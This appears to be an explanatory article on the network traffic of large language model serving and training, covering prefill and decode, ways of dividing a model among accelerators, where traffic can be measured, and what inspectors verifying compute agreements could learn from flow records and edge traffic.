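# Network traffic of language model serving, and how to tell it from training

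## How a model is served and how a training run differs

A large language model produces text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word. The predictions depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets during training by running the model over a very large body of text. Serving, also called inference, means running the trained model to answer requests. Training and serving both take place on clusters of accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks, and often use the same kinds of chip. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), GPUs and Google's TPUs are popular for both, and at the start of 2026 nobody had yet designed an accelerator solely for serving language models.

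An observer can therefore learn little about what a cluster is doing from its hardware, but may learn more from its network traffic. Even when encryption hides the contents, the observer can record which machines exchange data, how much they send and when. These records do not reveal the weights or the text, but the observer might be able to work out from them whether the machines are cooperating on a single job or handling many separate ones, which is much of the difference between training and serving.

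Cloud providers rent out accelerators but typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers help regulators by classifying the large workloads they host, mostly using information they already have, such as billing records and the network bandwidth in use between servers. They expected a large training run to show steady use of the accelerators, distinctive communication between servers and little traffic to or from the internet. Their legal example was US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report the largest training runs. The government rescinded that order in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

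Current US export rules give providers a weaker reason to distinguish training from serving. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, remote use of a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), and it applies whether the customer trains models or runs them. The kind of workload matters mainly because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. The Bureau did single out training in its earlier *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, where it told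 cloud providers to treat helping certain foreign customers to train certain models as a red flag. The government never enforced that rule and has formally withdrawn it.

The distinction would matter most under an international agreement. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues that would restrict or prohibit training above certain computing thresholds while allowing inference. This would work only if inspectors could tell the two apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, as a possible source of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on this idea with a design in which a device at the edge of the data centre records a timestamped digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves, and the operator must later show that its declared workloads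 match.

### The path of a request

When a user types a question into a chat application, the application sends the text over the internet to a gateway, a server at the edge of the service that checks the user's account and usage limits. The gateway passes the request to a router, which picks a replica, one complete running copy of the model, to answer it. Routers commonly favour a replica with a short queue. A small model may fit on a single accelerator, while a large one may need several servers, and a busy service runs many replicas.

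Software then splits the text into tokens, and the replica begins a forward pass, which is one run of a batch of tokens through all the layers of the model. Each layer of a typical language model consists mainly of an attention block, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's representation, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these scores to pick the next token.

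In the first phase of answering, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which is possible because every token of the prompt is already known. Prefill produces the first token of the answer and a store of intermediate results called the key-value (KV) cache.

In each layer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process token *i*, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token *j* up to and including *i* (written *q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub>*), and uses the results to decide how much of each value to mix in. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. *All About Transformer Inference* explains that once the replica has saved them in the cache, a new token needs only the dot products of its own query with the stored keys. The replica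 doesn't have to run the earlier tokens through the layers again.

In the second phase, decode, the model produces the rest of the answer step by step. It passes the newest token through all the layers, reads the cache, adds that token's keys and values to it, and picks the next token. The model repeats this until it produces an end-of-answer token or reaches a length limit. In the simplest case, an answer of 300 tokens takes one prefill and 299 decode steps. The service usually streams the tokens back through the gateway as they are produced, so text in a chat window arrives piece by piece.

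Real replicas serve many users at once. With continuous batching, they re-form the batch at every forward pass, so requests can join and leave while others continue. Many operators also run prefill and decode on separate groups of accelerators and send the KV cache between them. This is called prefill-decode disaggregation, and *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal AI computer, describes it as common in data centres.

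Two measures describe how fast the model's response feels to the user. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues, 2025) defines time to first token as the delay between a request arriving and the first token of output, and time per output token as the average time for each token after that. An answer of *n* tokens therefore takes the time to first token plus (*n* − 1) times the time per output token. If the first token took half a second and each later one 25 milliseconds, a 300-token answer would take about eight seconds, nearly all of it in decode.

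### Why prefill and decode have different limits

An accelerator has to fetch weights from its memory before it can calculate with them. For each token, a typical weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a two-byte weight gives one operation per byte fetched. The chip can therefore perform about 1,000 operations per byte when it prefills a 1,000-token prompt, but only one in a decode step for a single user.

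Every chip has a critical value of this ratio, which depends on its arithmetic speed relative to its memory bandwidth. Above that value the arithmetic units are the bottleneck, and below it they wait for data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) places prefill above the critical value and the attention part of decode far below it on essentially all current accelerators. Faster arithmetic therefore shortens the time to first token, while the time per output token depends mostly on memory bandwidth, as *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) also explains.

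Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* shows how memory bandwidth limits decode speed. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading the whole memory once takes about 24 milliseconds. If each token needs its own pass, a model that fills the memory can generate at most about 42 tokens per second for one user. Speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, can make generation up to twice as fast.

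Batching also helps, mainly in the feed-forward blocks. If 100 users share a decode step, each weight the chip fetches is used for 100 tokens, so these blocks can become limited by arithmetic, as in prefill. Attention gains much less, because each user's conversation has its own KV cache, which the chip must read separately.

Prefill is harder to tell from training than decode is. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* describes prefill as similar to training because both process every token of a sequence at the same time. Decode runs as a long series of small steps, which has no close counterpart in ordinary training on existing text.

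### Dividing a model among accelerators

Large models do not fit on one chip. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each needs about 200 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. Training often needs four to ten times the size of the model, because the chips must also hold intermediate results and other data used to update the weights. Serving needs memory for the KV cache as well as the weights. In both cases the operator has to divide the work among several chips, and there are four main ways to do this.

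Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across a group of accelerators. Each accelerator computes a partial result, and the group must combine these results within every layer before the calculation can continue. It does this with an all-reduce, which sums the data held by the accelerators and gives each of them the result.

Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different accelerators. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers, so eight accelerators could hold 12 each. Each accelerator sends its activations, the intermediate results for the tokens being processed, to the next one.

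Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A small routing network inside the model selects one or a few experts for each token. Expert parallelism places the experts on different accelerators, which then have to send tokens to the accelerators that hold the selected experts. They do this with an all-to-all, an operation in which every accelerator in a group sends different data to every other one. A second all-to-all returns the results.

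Data parallelism means running several copies of a model, or of part of it, on different data. For example, a service might run twenty replicas, each answering a different set of users. Training also uses data parallelism, but there it adds a requirement that the other three methods do not.

Operators combine these methods. The common arrangement, which Avesani and colleagues describe for training and Xu and colleagues for serving, is tensor parallelism inside a server, where links are fastest, and pipeline parallelism between servers. Some serving systems also divide a long text among accelerators, which *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists as context parallelism. An observer who recognises an all-reduce or an all-to-all can therefore tell how the operator divided the model, but not whether the model is being trained or served.

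### The networks in a cluster

Large clusters usually have a front-end network for requests, storage and management, and a faster back-end network that links accelerators across servers. In a serving cluster, the front-end network carries users' questions in. In a training cluster, as Avesani and colleagues describe, it brings in training data and carries away checkpoints, the saved copies of the model that let a run resume after a failure.

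Network engineers call traffic between a cluster and the outside world north-south, and traffic between machines inside the cluster east-west, though Avesani and colleagues also count traffic to storage systems as north-south. Most back-end networks rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write to another's memory without involving the second machine's processor.

The scale-up domain is a third level, below the back-end network. It consists of the accelerators in one server or rack that are joined by a dedicated link such as Nvidia's NVLink. Data on that link does not pass through the network switches. Some of these domains have become large. Zhu and colleagues mention Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, with 72 GPUs, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, with 384 accelerators. A replica that fits inside one domain can combine its partial results in every layer without sending them across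 the back-end network.

### One step of training

Training repeats a cycle called the training step a very large number of times. Each step begins with a forward pass much like the one in prefill. The model processes sequences from the training data and predicts the next token at every position. Since the data already contains the real next token, the software can calculate the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were.

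A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first, calculating the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. Rahman and Tajdari estimate that a backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. If the model spans several accelerators, the backward pass also creates its own traffic. In pipeline parallelism, for example, gradients travel back across the boundaries that activations crossed in the forward pass.

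A training run may do several backward passes before it updates the weights. Avesani and colleagues report that training runs typically process one to ten million tokens per step. GPT-3 used about 3.2 million. An accelerator cannot hold its whole share of those tokens at once, so it works through several smaller batches and adds up the gradients. In one of the paper's examples, eight GPUs train the small model GPT-2 on 524,288 tokens per step. Each GPU handles 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time, so it completes two forward and backward passes before it exchanges gradients with the other seven.

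Gradient synchronisation then gives every copy of the model the same gradients for its weight update. Each copy has processed different text and calculated different gradients, so an all-reduce combines them and sends the result to each one. Finally, an optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into new weights, makes the same change to every copy, so the copies are identical again when the next step begins.

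Many training systems save memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each accelerator, which collects the missing slices from the others shortly before it needs them. This changes when the accelerators exchange data and adds new exchanges, but they still have to arrive at one common set of weights.

### What copies of a model owe each other

Throughout a training run, all copies of the model must synchronise after every step or, in looser schemes, after a number of steps. Otherwise, each copy would follow its own gradients and their weights would drift apart, leaving the developer with several different models, each trained on a fraction of the data.

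Serving replicas do not need to synchronize their weights, because each loads the same weights at the start and answering requests does not change them. Serving involves only forward passes, as Xu and colleagues point out, so there are no gradients to combine. One user's answer also does not depend on the requests other replicas are handling. Two replicas could therefore keep answering if every link between them were cut, whereas cutting the links between two halves of a training run would halt it or leave two runs that no longer share a result.

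Weights that keep changing are a possible sign of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring an accelerator's memory for this, and estimates that such a method is less than three years away. It considers numerical precision a less reliable sign, since some developers train large models in the low-precision formats associated with serving. An observer on the network cannot see the memory, but may see the data that accelerators must exchange before each shared update to the weights.

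Serving replicas do not need to communicate, but operators may link them to reduce cost or increase speed, as they do when they move a KV cache from one group of servers to another. The test can also miss some training runs. A run with only one copy of the model has nothing to synchronise, and Avesani and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way on a single accelerator. A somewhat larger run could keep its copies inside one scale-up domain, where no switch would carry the exchange. The runs that regulators have worried about are much larger. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of accelerators, far more than any of these domains can hold.

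## Where to measure and what the measurements leave out

A large training run has to exchange gradients over the back-end network. An observer can miss this exchange by measuring a different network or averaging the traffic over too long a period.

### Measuring points from the outside in

The edge router connects a data centre to the internet and counts the bytes passing in each direction. It can usually export flow records, which give each connection's two addresses, times and amount of data. The data centre's operator can read these records, and the internet carrier can make its own count at its end. In a serving cluster, users' prompts and the model's answers pass through this router. Data that accelerators send to each other inside the building does not, so the router's records cannot show whether the accelerators are working together.

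The gateway decrypts users' requests, so its logs can include the account behind each request, the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer, and the time at which each token left. These logs belong to the company that runs the service. If that company rents its servers, the cloud provider normally cannot read them. An outside inspector would have to trust that the logs are complete.

Behind the gateway, front-end switches carry requests to the replicas and often connect the servers to storage, from which a replica loads its weights when it starts. Some clusters use a separate network for each. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 100 servers with eight H100 accelerators each. Every server has eight ports of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) for traffic between accelerators, two more for storage, and a slow one for management. The storage network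 has its own switches, so a recorder there would capture saved copies of a model but no gradients. An observer therefore needs to know how a cluster is cabled to interpret a lack of traffic on one link.

The back-end switches carry traffic between accelerators in different servers. This includes gradients during training, and during serving it can include KV caches, tokens on their way to experts, and the partial results of a replica that spans several servers. The data centre's operator controls these switches and can read a byte counter on every port. Many switches can also copy packet headers to a separate machine, which assembles them into flow records. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists the typical contents of such a record as the flow's start time, duration, size, source, destination and the switches along the way.

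Each server's network cards keep running totals of the bytes they send and receive. RDMA traffic bypasses the processor, so the operating system's ordinary statistics can miss it, and an observer needs the card's own RDMA counters. These counters show how much data a server sends, but not where the data goes. Whoever administers the server can read them. When a cloud provider rents out whole machines, the administrator is often the customer.

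An optical tap diverts part of the light in a fibre to a recorder, which receives a copy of every packet. Installing one requires physical access, but the inspector doesn't have to trust the operator's switches or servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a recording device at the edge of the data centre and notes that further taps on the back-end network could capture the tensors, the arrays of numbers that accelerators compute with.

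Storing all of that data would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the traffic at a tap between servers at around 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s), which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. An inspector would have to keep a random sample or analyse the data as it arrives.

### What encryption hides

Encryption between a user and the gateway hides the text of the conversation, but not the addresses, packet sizes or timing.

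Inside a cluster, RDMA traffic often travels unencrypted, so an inspector can read its headers. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) sets out the format for RDMA over Ethernet. Each packet's header gives the type of operation, such as a write into remote memory, and identifies the connection at the receiving card. The first packet of a write also gives the length of the whole transfer. The headers take up about 70 bytes of a packet that typically carries up to 4,096 bytes of data. For full packets, storing only the headers would take less than 2% of the space.

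How much an operator can hide depends on where encryption happens. If the servers encrypt everything above the network address (with IPsec, for example), the RDMA headers are hidden, but the servers' addresses and the packet sizes and times are still visible. MACsec, which encrypts the traffic on each cable separately, also hides the network addresses from a tap on the fibre. But the switches have to decrypt this traffic to forward it, so they can still produce flow records.

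Encryption matters more to an inspector who wants to check the actual calculations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the operator would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest using encryption to help inspectors. Encrypted links between accelerators might let an operator prove which chips are connected, or let a regulator limit how many can be connected.

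### Traffic that no switch carries

Traffic inside a scale-up domain never reaches a network card, so a tap on the back-end network misses it, just as the switches do.

This hidden traffic can be much larger than the visible part. In a 64-server job on the SAKURAONE cluster, Konishi and colleagues found that the accelerators on the busiest server moved an average of 502 GB/s each over NVLink. The server's network ports, one for each accelerator, carried about 22.6 GB/s each, so the switches handled about 4% of the combined traffic. The comparison is rough because the NVLink figure comes from a single reading and the port figure is an average over a minute. The hidden share also varies from job to job. In a second job on 32 servers, the NVLink figure was 114.5 GB/s and the busiest port carried 18.9 GB/s.

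The same model, serving the same users, can send heavy traffic through the back-end switches on one generation of hardware and almost none on another. Suppose an operator spreads a model's experts over 64 accelerators, and each accelerator sends equal amounts of data to the other 63. In servers with eight accelerators, only seven of those 63 are in the same server, so 89% of the traffic crosses the back-end network. In a rack that joins 72 accelerators by NVLink, none of it does.

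Measuring inside the domain would be hard and might not help much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that taps on individual chips would have to handle terabytes per second, and that manufacturers would need to redesign some of their most advanced hardware, including the proprietary NVLink. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes measuring bandwidth within servers as feasible but unlikely to separate training from serving, since both divide models among the accelerators in a server. The more serious loss from measuring only outside the domain is the gradient synchronisation of a training run small enough to fit inside one.

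### How averages hide short bursts

Most monitoring systems read byte counters at fixed intervals and divide the difference between readings by the time elapsed. This gives an average, which can be far below the rate during a burst.

Suppose a port sends at its full speed of 400 Gb/s for 50 milliseconds and is then silent for the rest of the minute. It has sent 400 × 0.05 = 20 gigabits, which averages to about 0.33 Gb/s over the minute, less than a thousandth of the port's capacity. Steady traffic at 0.33 Gb/s would produce the same one-minute average. A one-second interval containing the burst would show 20 Gb/s, and readings every 10 milliseconds would show the full 400 Gb/s for most of the burst.

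Konishi and colleagues calculated traffic on SAKURAONE from the network cards' counters over intervals of about 60 seconds. They warn that this smooths out bursts shorter than a second and may understate the peaks. The 22.6 GB/s they measured is less than a quarter of a port's nominal capacity of 100 GB/s, counting both directions. A port could reach that average by running steadily at just under a quarter of its capacity, or at full speed for about 14 seconds in every minute.

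Gradient synchronisation may also be a small part of a training run's communication. When Konishi and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-3 on 32 servers, transfers between pipeline stages took 91% of the communication time on the accelerator they profiled, and the all-reduce for gradients took less than 4%. These figures measure communication time on one accelerator, not bytes, but they suggest that an average over all traffic could reveal little about the gradient exchange that distinguishes training from serving.

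Some serving traffic is faster still. In an example by Calabria and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model performs 61 all-to-alls in a decode step of about 30 milliseconds, or about one every half millisecond. No practical byte counter would separate these all-to-alls, so an observer would need timestamps on individual packets.

Recording one packet in every 10,000, for example, preserves exact times while keeping the amount of data manageable. The 50-millisecond burst above contains about 600,000 packets of 4,096 bytes, so the recorder would capture roughly 60 of them, enough to show when the burst began and ended. This works badly for small transfers. A 64-kilobyte piece of a KV cache fills only 16 packets, so the recorder would miss it more than 99% of the time.

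Congestion signals offer indirect evidence of bursts. A switch can mark packets when a queue builds up and tell senders to pause when its buffers are nearly full. A queue forms only when packets arrive faster than the link can send them, so marks on a link with a low average load point to short bursts. SAKURAONE's switches start marking at a backlog of two megabytes, which a 400 Gb/s port takes 40 microseconds to clear. Konishi and colleagues did not record marks or pauses, so they could not tell whether congestion had slowed the traffic.

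### Assigning traffic to jobs

A byte counter on a switch adds up everything that passes through a port. If several jobs share the switch, the total doesn't show which of them sent the data.

Konishi and colleagues could not assign the switch counts on SAKURAONE to individual jobs, even though a single project had the whole cluster to itself. Their 64-server job ran across both halves of the cluster, but they had switch counters for only one half. At the job's peak, those switches recorded 45.2 GB/s to and from the servers, a quarter of the average combined rate of the busiest server's eight ports. The count for the 32-server job was too high, because a six-server job was using the same switches.

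Flow records make the problem much easier because they show which machines communicate. Jiang and colleagues have used them since October 2024 on a large commercial training platform, where the provider knows which machines each customer rents but not which of them work on the same job. Accelerators in different training jobs do not communicate, so the method starts with each accelerator in its own group and merges two groups whenever a flow connects them.

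Because traffic inside servers is hidden, one job looks like eight if the first accelerator in each server communicates only with the first accelerator in other servers, the second only with the second, and so on. The method therefore also merges groups that occupy the same set of servers.

It then divides the flows into training steps by looking for unusually long gaps, and examines each pair of communicating accelerators. Pairs that pass data along a pipeline send flows of a constant size within a step. Pairs that synchronise gradients send larger amounts, which the software splits into flows of different sizes. Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of records was enough to identify every job and its form of parallelism correctly, and that they reconstructed the timing of training steps with an error below 0.3%.

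These results show how much an observer can learn about training without seeing the contents of the traffic. They do not show that the method can tell training from serving, because it assumes that every job is a training job. In a serving cluster where any prefill server can send a KV cache to any decode server, the method would probably merge all the servers into one group and then look for training steps that do not exist. The customers also had no reason to disguise their work.

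### What network engineers measure in serving

Calabria and colleagues describe laboratory tests for comparing Ethernet networks used for serving. Their draft was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The July 2026 version covers KV cache transfers from prefill to decode servers, all-to-all exchanges between experts, and the routing of requests to servers. An August revision covers the same classes of traffic.

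For a KV cache transfer, testers measure the completion time and the sustained rate between network cards, using transfers from 64 kilobytes to one gigabyte. For an all-to-all, they measure how long the whole exchange takes and the bandwidth across the group. On the switches, they record buffer use, congestion marks and pauses, along with the average and peak load on the links. Where requests enter the system and answers leave it, they measure the time to first token and the delay between later tokens. The draft does not cover links inside a server.

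One test sends more requests than the prefill servers can handle and records the size and length of the resulting bursts and the gaps between them. An observer could calculate the same quantities from flow records on an unknown cluster. Calabria and colleagues expect these bursts to differ clearly from training traffic. A KV cache transfer starts whenever a prefill finishes, so the bursts are irregular, while the all-reduces of training come at predictable intervals. The tests assume this difference rather than demonstrate it. The draft reports no measurements from working clusters, and its tests use workloads the tester already knows.

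### The minimum set of measurements

To tell serving from training, an observer needs traffic records and some facts about the hardware. The time resolutions below follow from the examples above and are not an established standard.

| Measurement | Where to take it | Detail needed | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators, size of each scale-up domain, cabling | Inspection or the operator's records | One inventory, updated after changes | To judge how much traffic the switches cannot record |
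| Bytes in and out of the data centre | Edge router or optical taps | Each direction separately, every second, for at least a day | To see whether outside users drive the work |
| Flow records with source, destination, size, start and duration | Back-end switches or optical taps | Millisecond timestamps from synchronised clocks | To find groups that work together and exchanges that repeat |
| Byte counts on a sample of back-end ports | Network cards or switches | Every 10 milliseconds or less | To find the height, length and spacing of bursts |

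One minute of flow records was enough for Jiang and colleagues, but some training schemes synchronise only after many steps, so ruling them out takes hours or days of recording. The clocks that timestamp the records also need to agree, because bursts that reach hundreds of servers at the same moment suggest a shared step, while bursts spread at random over several seconds could come from separate requests.

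## Traffic between users and the service

A serving cluster processes requests that arrive from outside, while a training run can continue for weeks on data already stored in the cluster. Their north-south traffic should therefore differ, and an observer can measure all of it at the edge router.

### What one request looks like

For *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen team, measuring at the user's end of the connection. Their program sent prompts directly to each provider's API, the interface through which software uses a model. It ran in an isolated virtual network, which kept the computer's other traffic out of the recordings. They repeated the measurements over Ethernet, Wi-Fi and 5G. They also ran a Qwen model on their own machine, where they could leave the traffic unencrypted and see which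 packets belonged to which part of the exchange.

Each request went through four stages. The client and server set up the connection, the client uploaded the prompt, almost nothing passed in either direction while the server processed it, and the server returned the answer. The encrypted traffic from the commercial services had the same structure.

Streamed text arrived in small bursts, with a median gap of about 10 milliseconds. The gaps varied widely. A simulation that sent one token every 100 milliseconds differed from the measured distribution of gaps by 491% of the average gap, compared with about 4% for the simulation that Nguyen and colleagues built from their recordings. The gaps are not a direct measure of how fast the model generates tokens, because providers don't disclose how they group tokens into packets. Without streaming, the whole answer arrived at a near-constant rate, like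 a small file.

These recordings cover single requests through an API. When Nguyen and colleagues used ChatGPT in a browser, the same prompt produced several simultaneous connections and additional exchanges, so the four stages were harder to separate. At the edge router of a large service, thousands of requests overlap, so an observer can see the stages only by following connections one at a time.

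### How many bytes a request takes

Streaming sends much more data than the text itself, because each token typically travels in its own message with an identifier, a timestamp, the model's name and other fields. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates this overhead at about 200 bytes per token, which is about 40 times the size of the five-letter word "Hello". The paper uses the figure to size its proposed fingerprinting gateway, which sends only the fingerprints to the inspector. The gateway also overwrites unused header fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot hide messages in the headers or the packet timing.

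A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second would produce an estimated 40 GB/s of outgoing traffic. This is an upper bound because it assumes that every GPU decodes at full speed and that every message contains a single token. In practice, a service can compress its messages, put several tokens in each, or send the whole answer at once.

Prompts have much less wrapping because the client sends the whole text in one piece, but they are usually longer than the answers. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) studied 6.12 billion requests made in the year to April 2026 to a platform that hosts thousands of models. The totals work out to an average of about 5,850 input tokens and 412 output tokens per request. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) gives averages for three more specialised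 sets of requests: a recording from a coding service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, a test set of questions about long documents, and a set of difficult mathematics, coding and science problems.

The table converts these averages to bytes, assuming five bytes of text per token and 200 bytes for each message the service sends. It leaves out packet headers and connection setup.

| Requests | Average prompt (tokens) | Average answer (tokens) | Upload | Download, streamed | Download, all at once |
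|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year on a multi-model platform | 5,850 | 412 | 29 kB | 82 kB | 2.3 kB |
| Azure coding service | 2,556 | 23 | 13 kB | 4.6 kB | 0.3 kB |
| Questions about long documents | 105,000 | 17 | 525 kB | 3.4 kB | 0.3 kB |
| Difficult reasoning problems | 246 | 11,600 | 1.2 kB | 2,320 kB | 58 kB |

For an average request on the multi-model platform, the service sends out more data than it receives if it streams the answer, and much less than it receives if it doesn't. Nixon and colleagues found that streaming became less common over the year, while prompts grew longer and answers shorter. An observer therefore can't assume that a serving cluster sends out more data than it takes in.

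Prompt and answer lengths also vary widely around their averages. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that prompt lengths have a heavy tail, meaning that a small share of prompts are far longer than the rest. For most of the general-purpose models they studied, answer lengths closely followed an exponential distribution. Under this distribution, the number of tokens already generated doesn't help predict how many are still to come.

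### DeepSeek's traffic on one day

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published figures for a day of serving its V3 and R1 models, from noon on February 27 to noon on February 28, 2025, Beijing time. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces these figures. According to that copy, the service processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 GPUs each, or about 1,800 GPUs.

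The average outgoing traffic follows from the output tokens:

- 168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.94 million tokens per second
- 1.94 million × 200 bytes ≈ 389 megabytes per second, or about 3.1 Gb/s
- 3.1 Gb/s ÷ 1,814 GPUs ≈ 1.7 megabits per second for each GPU

A busy serving cluster can have very little outside traffic for its size. A single 400 Gb/s back-end port, like those on the SAKURAONE cluster, could carry more than 200,000 times the outside traffic of one GPU. If DeepSeek had sent each answer in one piece, the total would have been only about 0.1 Gb/s.

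At five bytes per token, the incoming text would average about 0.28 Gb/s. The service took in 3.6 times as many tokens as it generated, but with streaming it would have sent about 11 times as many bytes as it received. The 0.28 Gb/s estimate may be too high, because the input count can include earlier parts of a conversation that the service already holds and the user does not resend.

DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports that a single server processes 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or generates 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. At those rates, the day's tokens would need about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode. Together, these come to almost exactly the reported average, so the figures are consistent. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, which implies that the service was writing about 93,000 answers at any moment.

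Newer models and accelerators will have different throughputs, but the same calculation works for any service whose token counts are known.

### Daily cycles and short bursts

Traffic from people follows their daily and weekly schedules. For *BurstGPT*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2024) collected 10.31 million requests over 213 days from a regional service that gave more than 3,000 users access to OpenAI's models on Azure. Chat requests peaked during working hours and fell at night and on weekends. Requests through the API came in dense, irregular clusters, probably because programs sent many of them.

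Other services have similar cycles. Xiang and colleagues found peaks in the afternoon and lows in the early morning. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) places the low at 6 to 8 a.m. and the peak at 3 to 4 p.m., with a second busy period in the evening. Nixon and colleagues found that daily and weekly cycles on the platform they studied lasted all year, even as the total volume rose and fell. DeepSeek's service used 278 servers at its peak, 23% above its average, and the company used some of them for other work at night.

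A global service may have no daily cycle. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.48 billion requests to a worldwide marketplace for models and found no pronounced daily pattern in request volume, which they attribute to the platform's global reach. Steady outside traffic therefore does not rule out serving.

Request traffic also varies from second to second. *TokenScale* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a burst as any traffic above the running average for the minute. By that definition, an Azure recording is in a burst 47% of the time, and the average burst lasts 2.3 seconds. The 47% is weak evidence of large swings, because most fluctuating quantities are above their average about half the time. One of the BurstGPT recordings gives a better indication: about a quarter of its requests exceeded the capacity of a system built for three times the running average.

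Traffic is burstier on some services than on others. *JS$^2$* (2026) compares about an hour of Azure traffic with two hours of Alibaba traffic. The Azure traffic averaged 152 requests per minute and peaked at 632, while the Alibaba traffic averaged 359 and peaked at 488. *DualScale* (2026) examined a week of Azure traffic and found about twice as much variance between windows of a tenth of a second as between windows of roughly an hour.

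A few customers often send most of a large service's requests, which makes its traffic less smooth than it would be if requests were independent. With independent requests, the number arriving in a second would typically vary by about 1/√*N* of its average *N*, or 1% for a service that receives 10,000 requests per second. For one of Alibaba's models, Xiang and colleagues traced 90% of requests to 29 of 2,412 customers, and changes in those customers' activity explained most of the bursts. Requests for DeepSeek-R1 on the same cloud came from a broader group and arrived much more evenly.

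### Images, video and agents

Images can reverse the direction of most of the traffic. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a model to describe a picture, the upload was larger than the answer. When they asked for a picture, a short prompt led to a much larger download. ChatGPT can also send unfinished versions of an image before the final one. These arrived after long pauses, at intervals similar to those between a video player's buffer refills.

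Audio and video add further variation. Xiang and colleagues found that the sizes of images, recordings and videos cluster around certain values, because applications tend to send files in standard formats. One large customer sent only images of about 1,200 tokens each. When that customer became more active, the image load jumped while the text load stayed the same. Processing these files also delays the start of the answer. For half of the requests with images, at least three quarters of the time to first token passed before prefill began.

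A user can also send a link instead of a file, in which case the service downloads the file. The connection then starts inside the data centre and brings data in, as it does when a training cluster fetches part of its dataset. Timing could still help an observer tell the two apart, because downloads for users should closely follow individual requests.

Agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, send requests without waiting for a person to type. Nguyen and colleagues recorded a coding session in which one instruction from a person led to 24 prompts over 15 minutes. The traffic included file downloads, regular back-and-forth exchanges and irregular bursts in both directions. Nixon and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.5, a model that customers use heavily for coding and agents, received long prompts and gave short answers. Such a workload can send more data into the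 data centre than out of it, and can continue while its users are asleep.

### What a training cluster sends and receives

Text for training takes up little bandwidth. A run that reads 15 trillion tokens over 60 days, at five bytes per token, would need 75 terabytes of text. Downloading it as training proceeds would average only 0.12 Gb/s, less than a twentieth of the estimate for DeepSeek's streamed answers. The operator could also copy it in beforehand, which would take 100 minutes at 100 Gb/s. Video is much bulkier, so a run that trains on it might need large transfers throughout.

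Once training data has arrived, most of the traffic for loading it stays inside the building. DeepSeek's 3FS storage system, for example, supplies datasets to training runs and saves their checkpoints over an RDMA network. A checkpoint passes through an edge router only when the operator copies it outside the building. Sending a one-terabyte checkpoint at 100 Gb/s takes 80 seconds, so it would appear as a short, high-rate transfer to a single destination, with little traffic coming back.

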